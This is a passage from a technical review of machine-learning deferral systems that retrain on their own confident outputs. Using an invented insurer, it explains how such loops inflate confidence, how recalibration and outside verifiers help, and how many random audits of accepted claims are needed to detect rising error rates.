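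Moving the cut-off removes only errors with scores close to it, while random correction also removes some of the model's most confident errors. If the insurer raised its confidence threshold from 90% to 95%, it would still accept all the mistakes the model makes at 99%. Checking accepted claims at random would catch some of those.

Real reviewers don't choose what to correct at random, though. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people reviewed boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who could see the model's uncertainty about each box edited the low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who couldn't. Editing them less saves effort if the model is well calibrated. If it is overconfident, reviewers will leave more of its confident errors in the labels for the next round.

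Old data also protected the models. When Adam and colleagues kept all earlier data, frequent small updates did no more harm than rare large ones. When they discarded older data as new data arrived, frequent updates were significantly worse, because flipped labels made up a larger share of the training set. The decisions the insurer's adjusters made before the model was introduced offer the same protection.

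Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding the wrong labels afterwards by ranking suspicious ones, and none did better than chance on a set of credit records. On the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to drop every new case for which the model had predicted death. The insurer could do something similar by excluding all accepted outputs from its training data, which would turn its mixed design back into a human-label design.

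### A deferral system that supplies its own correct answers

Adam and colleagues could compare the corrupted outcomes with the true ones, but many organisations have no set of correct answers. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study what they call a *closed deferral pipeline*, in which the people who handle deferred cases also provide the training labels, although they make mistakes. The system combines the answers of the people and the classifier, treats the combined decision as correct, and gives more weight to the people or classifier that agreed with it.

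They show how this can preserve a bias that most of the experts share. Suppose an insurer has ten adjusters. Eight are always right on city claims but only half the time on farm claims, and the reverse is true for the other two. At first, the system picks an adjuster at random for each claim, so it gets 90% of city claims right and 60% of farm claims. In general, if a share *α* of the experts is weak on the same group, the accuracy gap is *α* − 0.5, which is 30 points here.

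The system now learns from its decisions on farm claims. Since the chosen adjuster's answer becomes the label, that adjuster always counts as right. Suppose the system raises the chosen adjuster's chance of getting the next farm claim from 10% to 19% and lowers each of the others' from 10% to 9%.

| Adjuster chosen for the farm claim | Chance | Accuracy on the next farm claim |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two farm specialists | 20% | rises from 60% to 64% |
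| One of the eight city specialists | 80% | falls from 60% to 59% |

The average change is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 points. Keswani and colleagues prove that the expected gap stays the same for any share *α*. The system rewards adjusters for being chosen, whether or not they were right, so it can't learn which adjusters are good at farm claims.

This would change if a supervisor checked each answer and the adjuster lost nine points for a wrong one instead of gaining nine. City specialists would then gain and lose points equally often on farm claims, while farm specialists would only gain them. Accuracy on farm claims would initially rise by an average of 0.8 points per step.

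Although the average stays at 60%, individual systems move away from it. On average, if the first choice raises accuracy to 64%, the next step raises it by another 0.4 points, and if the first choice lowers it to 59%, the next step lowers it by another 0.1 points. Chance differences in the first step therefore tend to grow, and that step goes against the farm claims four times out of five.

Keswani and colleagues found that a little prior knowledge about the experts can prevent this. They simulated two experts, each always right on one group of cases but only 20% of the time on the other. When the system started with no preference between them, its accuracy was about 60%. When it started with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in favour of the more accurate expert for each group, its accuracy reached 92% in one run.

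The classifier then took over about 80% of decisions in the group where it could learn to tell the two answers apart. In the other group, the classifier's data didn't separate the answers, and the expert kept making most of the decisions. Oversight therefore faded mainly where the classifier could do the expert's job. The experts were all simulated, so the results don't show how well an insurer could judge its adjusters' strengths in advance.

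### Self-updating models that improved

In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020) found a much more encouraging result, with models that retrained on their own answers generally doing better than models that stayed unchanged. In a two-moons test that began with 20 labelled examples, self-updating raised accuracy by more than 2 percentage points as new examples arrived. In a test of detecting ships in satellite images, adding the model's own labels improved its performance by about 10% when people had labelled only 5 to 10% of the images. The advantage shrank as the number of human labels grew.

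Doak and colleagues' results conflict with the hospital simulation less than they appear to. They compared self-updating with a static model trained on very few labels, which left a lot to gain from seeing how new cases cluster. Their new cases came from the same source as the old ones, and they did not test how self-updating copes with gradual change. In the hospital simulation, the models started with three years of records and ran for two decades while the patient population changed.

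The ship detector's success also doesn't show whether a deferring system would stay safe, because the researchers measured accuracy, not calibration. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of starting labels, and was about 15% lower in the two-moons test with a different set of labelled points.

Doak and colleagues then gave the ship detector a starting set with 20% wrong labels. Self-updating still beat the unchanged model, and it worked best when combined with a method that finds and removes suspicious labels. But the combination was only slightly better than cleaning the starting labels and never updating the model. The researchers suspect *model coupling*, in which the cleaning method and the classifier agree so closely that the method finds no errors to remove. An insurer could have the same problem if it checked its claims model with a second model built from the same records.

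*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism. It proves that, in its setting, retraining finds *stable signals*, which are influences on the outcome that don't depend on the model. This can happen even when those influences are weaker than the model's own. Some researchers, including Taori and Hashimoto, worry instead that feedback amplifies a model's own behaviour.

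The labels for the insurer's theft claims contain no such signal, because the model supplied all of them. A few human labels would help, but how much depends on how the model produces the rest. Suppose an adjuster labels a random 5% of theft claims, and each retraining round sets the model's confidence in "pay" to the share of "pay" labels. "Pay" is right on 60% of these claims, and the model's confidence starts at 92%.

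If the model labelled the other 95% by sampling, its new confidence would be

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 92% = 90.4%.

The human labels would slowly win, halving the gap of 32 points in about 14 rounds. But a claims model always gives its most likely answer, so its new confidence would be

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 100% = 98%.

It would stay at 98% in every later round, with the same 5% of human labels. In the theory, each model's predictions are a constant plus a linear function of the previous model's. Labelling by sampling fits that description, but always choosing the likelier answer doesn't.

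### Evidence from working systems

These effects are hard to observe in hospitals. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) reports that few approved AI medical devices have any documented retraining after deployment. Researchers therefore mostly simulate the retraining on real patient records.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports one such simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions. After a single retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly predicts will survive. A mortality model newly trained after a kidney injury model had been in use also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

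In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues found a smaller effect in CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff about deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts after 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act.

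The researchers then used these observations to model what retraining would do. They tried different values for the chance that an alert saves a patient, and 10% came closest to what they had seen. Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the changes added up.

The small effect is reassuring about hospitals where clinicians often decide for themselves. It is weaker evidence about an insurer, because the insurer's labels shift the model in the opposite direction. When an alert saves a patient, the hospital records no deterioration, so the successful alert looks like a false alarm. Retraining then lowers the model's scores for similar patients. The insurer's accepted answers always look correct in its database, so retraining raises the model's confidence.

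Bilionis and colleagues tested retraining on labels the model could not influence. They used recorded blood-sugar measurements from 496 young people with diabetes and trained models to predict weeks with several severe highs. Models did best when they trained on all past data or on a random sample of it. Models that trained only on the latest batch had less stable results and larger differences between groups of patients. A model that never retrained was not always the worst. An insurer that keeps only recent claims therefore risks similar problems even if every label is correct.

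Adam and colleagues also cite some evidence from outside medicine, a 2020 analysis by Malik of the property website Zillow, which publishes estimates of house prices. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up. As with the hospital alerts, the model's output changed the outcome, and the analysis looked back at existing data instead of comparing ways of retraining.

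### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act already addresses this kind of loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and they must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. The article doesn't limit the deferral rate or the accepted error rate, and it doesn't require a particular safeguard such as a random audit.

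The rule does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention property claims, so a model that decides theft and vandalism claims would probably fall outside the rule.

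## Which changes to retraining keep confidence in line with accuracy?

Fresh human labels can stop a model from drifting indefinitely, even if the model supplies most of its own training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit on this drift that depends on the share of new labels that come from people. But the proof assumes that people label a random sample of all cases, whereas adjusters label only the claims the model defers. Better training methods and recalibration can remove much of a model's general overconfidence, but neither can reveal a type of claim on which the model is confidently wrong.

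### How much human data the loop needs

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a collection of photographs of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses. The pictures don't show which, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If the collection starts with 300 photographs and the model labels 300 more, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that sampled its answers would label about two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse", so the share would stay about the same.

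The theorem is about statistics of this kind. Its *calibration error*, δ, is the largest gap that training can create between the share of "nurse" in a model's answers and the share in its training data. Unlike the expected calibration error, δ compares answers with labels and ignores confidence. In the example, δ is 33 points for the model that always gives the likelier answer and zero for the model that samples.

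In each round, people label *m* new cases and the model labels *k*. The new labels join the old data, and the next model trains on everything. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, then after any number of rounds

bias amplification ≤ (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose the share of "nurse" in the training data is *b* points too high. The next model's answers are then too high by at most *b* + δ. The human labels are right on average, so the whole new batch is too high by at most

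*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (*b* + δ).

The data stop getting worse when this equals *b*, which happens at *b* = *k*δ/*m*. The model trained on those data adds another δ, for a total of (*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, half of them dogs. They began with 50,000 correctly labelled images and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of the model's answers that were "dog" rose by 0.8 points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy also rose, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement in both cases.

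The loop was much less stable when δ was large. In another test, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. About 70% of the people in the categories the researchers tracked were women, but the first model answered "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model answered "woman" 97% of the time when it labelled 80% of the new images and 95% when it labelled half. Because the starting gap was 20 points, a limit of twice that gap still allows 100%, so even human labels for half the new data gave little protection.

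Taori and Hashimoto didn't study deferral, but their formula is easy to apply to it. If people label a share *d* of the new data, the factor is 1/*d*, and in the insurer's mixed design *d* is the deferral rate. The last column of the table uses a more exact form of the theorem and assumes that the insurer keeps all its old data and, as in the dog test, adds a tenth of the original amount each round.

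| Deferral rate | Factor in the long run | Factor after 90 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 50 | 3.2 |

A falling deferral rate therefore weakens the guarantee, but a large store of old human labels delays the effect for a long time. If the insurer trained only on the latest batch, the factor at a 2% deferral rate would reach about 10 after ten rounds.

### Where the human labels fall

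This calculation is too optimistic for a deferring system, because the adjuster's labels aren't a random sample. The adjuster sees none of the theft claims, on which the model is 92% confident but right only 60% of the time, so *m* is zero for them. The factor is then *k*/0, so the theorem sets no limit, whatever the overall deferral rate.

*A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (2023) divides the labelling between people and the model in the same way, but warns that using a network's overconfident predictions to correct labels can bias the model further.

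Even randomly chosen human labels would correct the model's confidence on theft claims by themselves only if there were many of them. When an adjuster labelled a random 5% of these claims in the earlier example, the model's confidence stayed at 98%. If the adjuster labelled a random share *d*, confidence would be 1 − 0.4*d*, which falls below 90% only if *d* is more than a quarter. With fewer human labels, the model would go on deciding theft claims alone, unless the insurer gave the human labels extra weight or kept the model's labels out of training.

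Training loss may not show that a model's accuracy is falling. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a loop on CIFAR-10 in which researchers used the model's predictions to choose which labels to flip in one category. Average accuracy on that category fell to between 23% and 50%, depending on how long the loop ran. The training loss rose briefly, then fell and stayed stable, because the model was fitting the wrong labels well.

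### Changing how the model trains

Researchers working on image models reduced confirmation bias with mixup and more human labels in each batch. Sumit and colleagues tested other changes on a language model, in the same five-round loop where standard self-training had produced a drift of 4.9 points. A negative drift means underconfidence. Each row after the first averages three runs.

| Training method | Drift (points) | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
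|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | calibrated | 0.711 | 86.7% |
| Standard self-training | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| 50% reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

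The first three changes kept the model close to calibrated without clearly improving its ranking. The simplest is to train on each answer only once, which also saves computing time. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability over several answers, which is the reverse of the penalty Grandvalet and Bengio used to make classifiers more certain.

*Truncated cross-entropy* comes from *ForTIFAI*, where it let models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. It sets the loss to zero wherever the model already gives the label a probability above a cut-off, which was 0.9 in Sumit and colleagues' test. Every pseudo-label in the insurer's system comes from a claim at or above 90% confidence, so the loss would be zero for almost all of them at the start of training. The pseudo-labels could still keep confidence from falling far below 90%, however.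 If the adjuster's labels on similar claims pulled confidence on theft below that level, the loss on the theft pseudo-labels would no longer be zero, and training on them would push confidence up again.

A cut-off that is too low creates the opposite problem. *ForTIFAI* gives the example of a model that fits a bell curve to its own samples and favours those near the centre, so the curve gets narrower. By the paper's formula, if the variance would otherwise shrink by 10% per round, ignoring the central 10% of samples roughly cancels the shrinkage. Ignoring the central 20% makes the variance grow by about 12% per round instead.

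The *focal loss* gradually reduces the weight of confident labels. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label and γ sets how steeply the weight falls. If γ is 2, a "pay" label on a theft claim raises the log-odds by only 0.0015 instead of 0.08. But the focal loss also distorts confidence when the labels are correct. If "pay" is right for 90% of a group of claims, training on human labels would settle at a confidence of about 69%. A model can therefore become underconfident and still rank its answers well, because groups with higher accuracy still end up with higher confidence.

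Sampling two answers to each question probably improves the ranking for a different reason. The two samples usually agree when the model knows the answer and often differ when it is unsure. Training on conflicting answers lowers the model's confidence on just those questions. In a single run with four samples, the drift was −12.9 points, so the model was more underconfident than with two samples, and AUROC was no higher. A deferring classifier would gain little from this method, because its threshold rejects the less likely answer before it can become a label.

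Mixing in reference answers, which come from the dataset instead of the model, is the standard defence against model collapse. Replacing half of the model's answers with them left it underconfident by 19 points, the largest drift in the table. Replacing a quarter left it underconfident by 13.9 points in one run. Where the model is confidently wrong, the correct answers differ from its own, so training on them lowers its confidence, as the adjuster's labels did on vandalism claims.

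The old temperature accounts for much of the overshoot. It was set to about 10.5 to correct the original model's severe overconfidence. Reference answers made the model itself less overconfident, reducing its uncorrected calibration error by 7.2 points, so the old correction became too strong. With two possible answers, for example, dividing the log-odds by 10.5 turns a confidence of 99.997% into 73%, but it turns 99.3% into 62%. If an insurer added many human labels and kept its old temperature, the model would defer more often, and adjusters would review claims that it could safely have decided.

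Three runs were too few to show whether the focal loss does more than training less would. The best combination was the focal loss followed by a new temperature, which cut the calibration error from 14.7 to 9.4 points and kept the better ranking. Its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard self-training that was also given a new temperature.

### Recalibrating with labels

To refit the temperature after a retraining round, the insurer needs claims with known correct answers that were not used in training. It runs the retrained model on them, saves the raw scores, and tries different temperatures. For each temperature, it calculates the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), and it keeps the temperature with the lowest average. It then divides the raw scores for every new claim by that temperature before applying the confidence threshold.

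After five rounds of inflation in the invented model, the log-odds had grown by a factor of 1.25⁵, or about 3.05. Refitting the temperature would give a value of about 3.05 and fully reverse the inflation. The deferral rate would rise from 34.5% back to 80%, and the accepted error rate would fall from 16.4% back to 5%.

The labelled claims have to include accepted ones. Training on the adjuster's decisions has already brought confidence into line with accuracy on deferred claims. If the insurer fitted the temperature to those claims alone, the best value would be close to 1, and confidence on the theft claims would stay at 92%.

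In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate online content, the best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. These temperatures left the error–coverage curve unchanged, so they would help an operator who uses a fixed confidence threshold but not one who always defers the same share of cases.

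### Recalibrating without labels

Developers can also recalibrate a model without correct answers if an earlier version of it was well calibrated. Language models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text and become overconfident when developers train them further to be helpful. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had both versions of a model answer the same unlabelled questions, then chose the temperature that brought the later version's probabilities closest to the earlier one's.

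This goes wrong when the two versions disagree. Suppose the insurer's original model answers "refuse" on a claim with 70% confidence, so it gives "pay" only 30%, and the retrained model answers "pay". Changing the temperature can't take the retrained model's confidence in its top answer below 50%. The closest match is therefore 50%, which requires an infinite temperature. If there are enough such claims, the overall temperature is set too high and the model becomes underconfident.

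Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both versions give the same answer. On exam questions in 57 subjects, this reduced the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points. Fitting the temperature on labelled questions, with only a few per subject, reduced it to 9.7 points. The earlier version of GPT-4o isn't public, so the researchers used another company's model as the reference, and the error on medical questions fell from 21.2 to 7.0 points. At every confidence threshold they tried, the answers above the threshold were also more accurate after recalibration.

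Sumit and colleagues used a simpler method, *entropy matching*. They calibrated the original model once with labels and measured its average entropy on a set of questions. After each retraining round, they chose the temperature at which the new model had the same average entropy on those questions. For every training method except one, which they tried only once, the resulting calibration error was within 1 point of the error after refitting on labels. Entropy matching also reduced the error from 24.7 to 5.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference answers alone.

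Entropy matching suits those models because their accuracy hardly changed from round to round. It treats all extra certainty as inflation, so it would also remove confidence justified by higher accuracy. In the earlier example of a model that improves from 75% to 80% accuracy, calibrated confidence would lower the deferral rate from 80% to 75%. Matching the old model's entropy would require a temperature of about 1.2 and raise the deferral rate to 83%. That mistake is safe, but the insurer would pay for retraining and get more work for its adjusters. If retraining made the model less accurate, the mistake would be dangerous, because the method would make the worse model as confident as the old one.

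Results are less dependable when models write free text. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the earlier version of a model to score the later version's written answers. For one version of Llama 3.1, this cut the calibration error on trivia questions from 17.3 to 3.1 points, close to the 2.3 points achieved by fitting on labels. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the error fell from 52.6 to 29.6 points, compared with 9.1 using labels. An insurer could use a label-free temperature between checks, but it would need some labelled claims to find out whether that temperature worked nearly as well as one fitted on labels or much worse.

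### Confident errors in one group

A temperature is one number for all claims, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on one type and underconfident on another. Suppose the model is 92% confident on each of 100 theft claims and 400 hail claims, and it gets 60 of the theft claims and all of the hail claims right. Its overall accuracy is 460 out of 500, or 92%, which matches its confidence, so the best temperature is 1. The insurer would change nothing, and the model would still be 92% confident on the theft claims, where it makes all 40 of its mistakes.

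The same thing happened in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), which tested three ways of training a classifier to detect abusive comments. The best temperature was 1.0 for all three. The standard classifier had an overall calibration error of only 1.3 points, but its confident mistakes on comments that mentioned particular groups of people passed the confidence filter. On comments mentioning white people, the error rate among accepted answers stayed at 14% or more for every training method, however many cases the classifier deferred.

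A separate temperature for theft claims would help. It would have to be about 6, which lowers a confidence of 92% to 60% and sends every theft claim to an adjuster. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) extends this idea by requiring confidence to match accuracy within many, possibly overlapping groups. The insurer would still need checked answers from each group and a reason to check theft claims separately. Changing the temperature also can't correct a wrong answer, as *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) points out.

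### What an outside verifier adds

An outside verifier, either a person or a separate model, checks answers before they become training labels, which adds information the model didn't have. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unverified arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000. Results improved consistently as the verifier got better.

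Over many rounds of retraining, the model takes on the verifier's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves this for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to what the verifier's own estimate predicts. Filtering makes the model's estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's. If the number of verified examples keeps growing, the distance between the two estimates shrinks to zero. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the model's final estimate.

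Suppose the average repair costs £10,000, the insurer's model estimates £8,000, and the verifier estimates £11,000. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimate rises to £8,600, then £9,080, and reaches about £10,020 after five rounds, which is almost exactly right. An insurer that judged the verifier by those five rounds would conclude that it worked perfectly. But the insurer can't know when the estimate is right, and further rounds move it towards £11,000.

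In the paper's experiments, generative models mostly improved early and then levelled off. One model learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the 10% of its drawings that a verifier rated most realistic. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, its drawings deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. *Spend Wisely* (2025) also found that performance improved at first and later declined when each round used the same amount of filtered data, and that increasing the amount made decline less likely.

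How a deferring system handles the answers its verifier rejects also matters. Suppose a perfect verifier checks 100 theft claims that the model has answered "pay", keeps the 60 correct answers and discards the other 40. The remaining labels are all correct, but they are also all "pay", so training still pushes the model's confidence in "pay" on theft claims towards 100%. Cacioli's attempt to teach a model from its correct answers alone failed for a similar reason. If an adjuster instead relabels the 40 rejected claims "refuse", 60% of the theft labels are "pay", and training brings the model's confidence in "pay" down to 60%.

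## How many accepted cases should people check, and where should the threshold sit?

An insurer that wants to know whether the error rate among its accepted claims has doubled from 2% to 4% needs to check about 390 of them, chosen at random. The number is nearly the same whether the model decides 5,000 claims a month or 5 million. The insurer needs to check more if it wants an answer for each type of claim, or if it uses the same audits to choose between several thresholds.

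### Sample sizes for a random audit

In the simplest random audit, every accepted claim has the same chance of review, such as 10%. The share of audited claims that are wrong then estimates the error rate among all accepted claims.

If people audit 149 accepted cases and find no errors, that supports an error rate below 2% among accepted cases, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audits would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 149. Even a model with a true error rate of 1% would usually fail this test, since the chance of finding no errors in 149 audits would be only 22%. If the sample contains one error, it takes 236 audits to support the same conclusion.

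Detecting a rise is a different calculation. If the insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the usual normal approximation gives

*n* ≈ [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

| Rise in the accepted error rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 |
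| 2% to 3% | 1,400 |

These figures assume that the insurer already knows the old error rate. If it has to estimate both the old and new rates from audits, distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 900 audits before retraining and 900 after.

In the earlier example where retraining moved water-damage claims above the threshold, the error rate among accepted claims rose from 5% to 10%. If the insurer audited a tenth of the 600 claims accepted each month, it would check 60 a month and need two and a half months to reach 150 audits. By then, almost 90 extra wrong answers would have gone out.

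The insurer can catch this kind of error faster if, before deploying the new model, it lists the recent claims that the new model would accept but the old one deferred. An adjuster has already decided all of them, so if the insurer kept some out of training, it can use those to find that the model is right on only 65% of the water-damage claims. The insurer still needs random audits for claims that both models accept, such as theft.

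Each type of claim needs its own sample. Suppose theft claims make up 2% of accepted claims, and the model is wrong on 40% of them but right on everything else. The error rate across all accepted claims is then only 0.8%. If the insurer audited 149 accepted claims at random, about three would be theft claims, and 30% of the time it would find no errors. If it instead audited six random theft claims, it would find at least one error 95% of the time. A high error rate in a small group therefore takes few audits to detect if the insurer samples that group separately. Ruling out low error rates takes many more audits. With ten types of claim, the insurer would need at least 1,490 to show that the error rate is below 2% in each.

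All of this assumes the auditors are right. If they see the model's answer first and miss a third of its mistakes, a true error rate of 6% looks like 4%. Auditors should therefore decide each claim before they see the model's answer.

### Combining audits with deferred cases

The insurer also has an adjuster's decision on every deferred claim. Pooling these with the audits without weighting would heavily over-represent deferred claims. But a random audit gives every accepted claim some chance of review, which a strict threshold alone does not, so the insurer can correct the imbalance by weighting each audited claim by one divided by its chance of review.

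Before the water-damage retraining, the model was right on 385 of 500 deferred claims. Suppose the insurer audits 50 of the 500 accepted claims and finds 47 right. Pooling them without weights gives an accuracy of 432 out of 550, or 79%. With a weight of 10 on each audited claim, the estimate is

(385 + 10 × 47) / 1,000 = 85.5%,

which is close to the true 86%.

The same weights work in training. If the insurer trains only on human labels and weights the audited ones, the model's confidence on theft claims moves towards its true accuracy on them, 60%. The drawback is noise, because at an audit rate of 1%, one audited mistake counts as 100 mistakes.

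*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an estimator that can reduce this noise by starting from a prediction for every case. If *m* is the predicted chance that an answer is wrong, *Y* is 1 if it really is wrong, and *φ* is its chance of an audit, the estimated error rate is the average over all cases of

*m* + (*Y* − *m*)/*φ* if the case was audited, and *m* otherwise.

Suppose the insurer predicts a 5% chance of error on each of 500 accepted claims, or 25 errors. Its 50 audits should then contain 2.5 errors, but they contain 5. Each audited claim represents ten accepted claims, so the 2.5 extra errors add 25 to the estimate, which becomes 50 errors, or 10%. The correction removed the bias even though the predictions were badly wrong. Good predictions would need only small corrections, which would make the estimate less noisy.

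The insurer has to fix each claim's chance of being audited in advance, draw each audit independently, and make each prediction without using that claim's own audit. The chances can differ between claims, so the insurer could audit half of all theft claims and 5% of hail claims. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends random human audits over a panel of AI judges whenever there is money for the audits, because their validity depends only on a procedure the evaluator controls.

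### Looking at the results more than once

An insurer that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Statisticians avoid this with *anytime-valid* bounds, which hold across all the checks together, so the insurer can look at the results after each audit.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) builds such a bound for the accepted error rate by writing it as a ratio:

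(share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong) / (coverage).

To get an upper bound on the accepted error rate, divide an upper bound on the share of all claims that are accepted and wrong by a lower bound on coverage, the share of claims the model accepts. For example, if at most 1.5% of all claims are accepted and wrong, and the model accepts at least half of all claims, the accepted error rate is at most 3%.

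The monitor in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) keeps a bound of this kind for each candidate threshold and uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. Testing several candidates requires stronger evidence for each. With ten candidates, a one-off audit that finds no errors would have to reach a 0.5% significance level instead of 5%, which takes 263 audited answers above each threshold instead of 149.

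The monitor works best when every case's outcome is known, but the paper also considers systems that learn outcomes only for the answers they give. Without audits, a deferring system learns outcomes only for the cases it defers, so it fits neither description.

### Setting the threshold on random labels

Commercial data-labelling services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth face a similar choice of threshold. They want a model to label most of a large dataset while people label the rest. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed how this works:

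1. People label two random sets of cases. The system trains on one and keeps the other aside as *validation data*.
2. The system trains a model on the human-labelled training set.
3. For each possible threshold, it measures the model's error rate on the validation cases above that threshold and adds a safety margin for chance. It picks the lowest threshold at which the total is within the tolerance, and ignores thresholds with too few cases above them.
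4. The model labels every case above the chosen threshold, and those cases leave the pool. Validation cases above the threshold leave too, so that the remaining validation data still resemble the remaining pool.
5. People label another batch, mostly cases on which the model is unsure. These labels join the training set, and the process returns to step 2.

The model's own labels go into the finished dataset but never into the training set, so the model can't become more confident by training on its own answers. If it became overconfident in some other way, the random validation data would reveal it.

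The researchers tested the method with and without the safety margin. The table shows the share of cases the machine labelled and the error rate among those cases.

| Data and tolerance | Validation labels | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5% | 200 | 4.8% wrong, 83% labelled | 2.3% wrong, 68% labelled |
| Film reviews, 5% | 1,000 | 4.7% wrong, 93% labelled | 1.6% wrong, 70% labelled |
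| Photographs, 10% | 2,000 | none labelled | none labelled |
| Photographs, 10% | 6,000 | 14.2% wrong, 17% labelled | 10.6% wrong, 10% labelled |
| Photographs, 10% | 10,000 | 13.4% wrong, 44% labelled | 9.0% wrong, 32% labelled |

The film reviews have two categories, but the photographs have 200, and the system set a separate threshold for each category. Even 10,000 validation labels provide only about 50 per photograph category, so checking every category takes a lot of labeling.

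In theory, the excess error stays in proportion to a tolerance *ε* if the validation data in each round grows as 1/*ε*², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues also show that this rate is close to the best possible in general. With too few labels, the true error rate has at least a one-in-four chance of exceeding the estimate by more than *ε*. The audit figures above grow more slowly, roughly doubling when both error rates halve, because counts of rare errors vary less. The general result also has to cover common errors, and every model and threshold the system might choose.

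A poor model can still be useful under this scheme. In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles and the model could only separate them with a straight line, so it was wrong on half the points. A single trained model with a threshold could label about a quarter of the points. The repeated procedure labelled almost all the points with less than 1% error, because it fitted a new line to the remaining points in each round.

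A deferring system can't copy the procedure exactly. The theory assumes a fixed pool of cases and people who never make mistakes, but new claims keep arriving and adjusters do make mistakes. The insurer would need new labels on randomly chosen claims after each retraining round.

Better confidence scores let a system label more cases automatically with the same validation data. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was right on only 55% of images, then ran one round of auto-labelling with a 5% error tolerance. Using the network's ordinary confidence scores, the system labelled 2.9% of the images and got 10% of those wrong. After the researchers adjusted the temperature, it labelled 4.9% and got 14% of those wrong. Both error rates exceeded the tolerance, possibly because so few images cleared either threshold that the system had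 little evidence for setting it.

The paper's own method, Colander, uses half of the validation data to train a small extra network, which computes a new confidence score from the classifier's last two layers. Training rewards this network for accepting many images and penalises it for accepting ones the classifier got wrong. Colander uses the other half of the data to set the threshold. It labelled 50% of the images with an error rate of 3.4%. Unlike a new temperature, it changed the ranking, so the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much less.

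### Learning only from deferred cases

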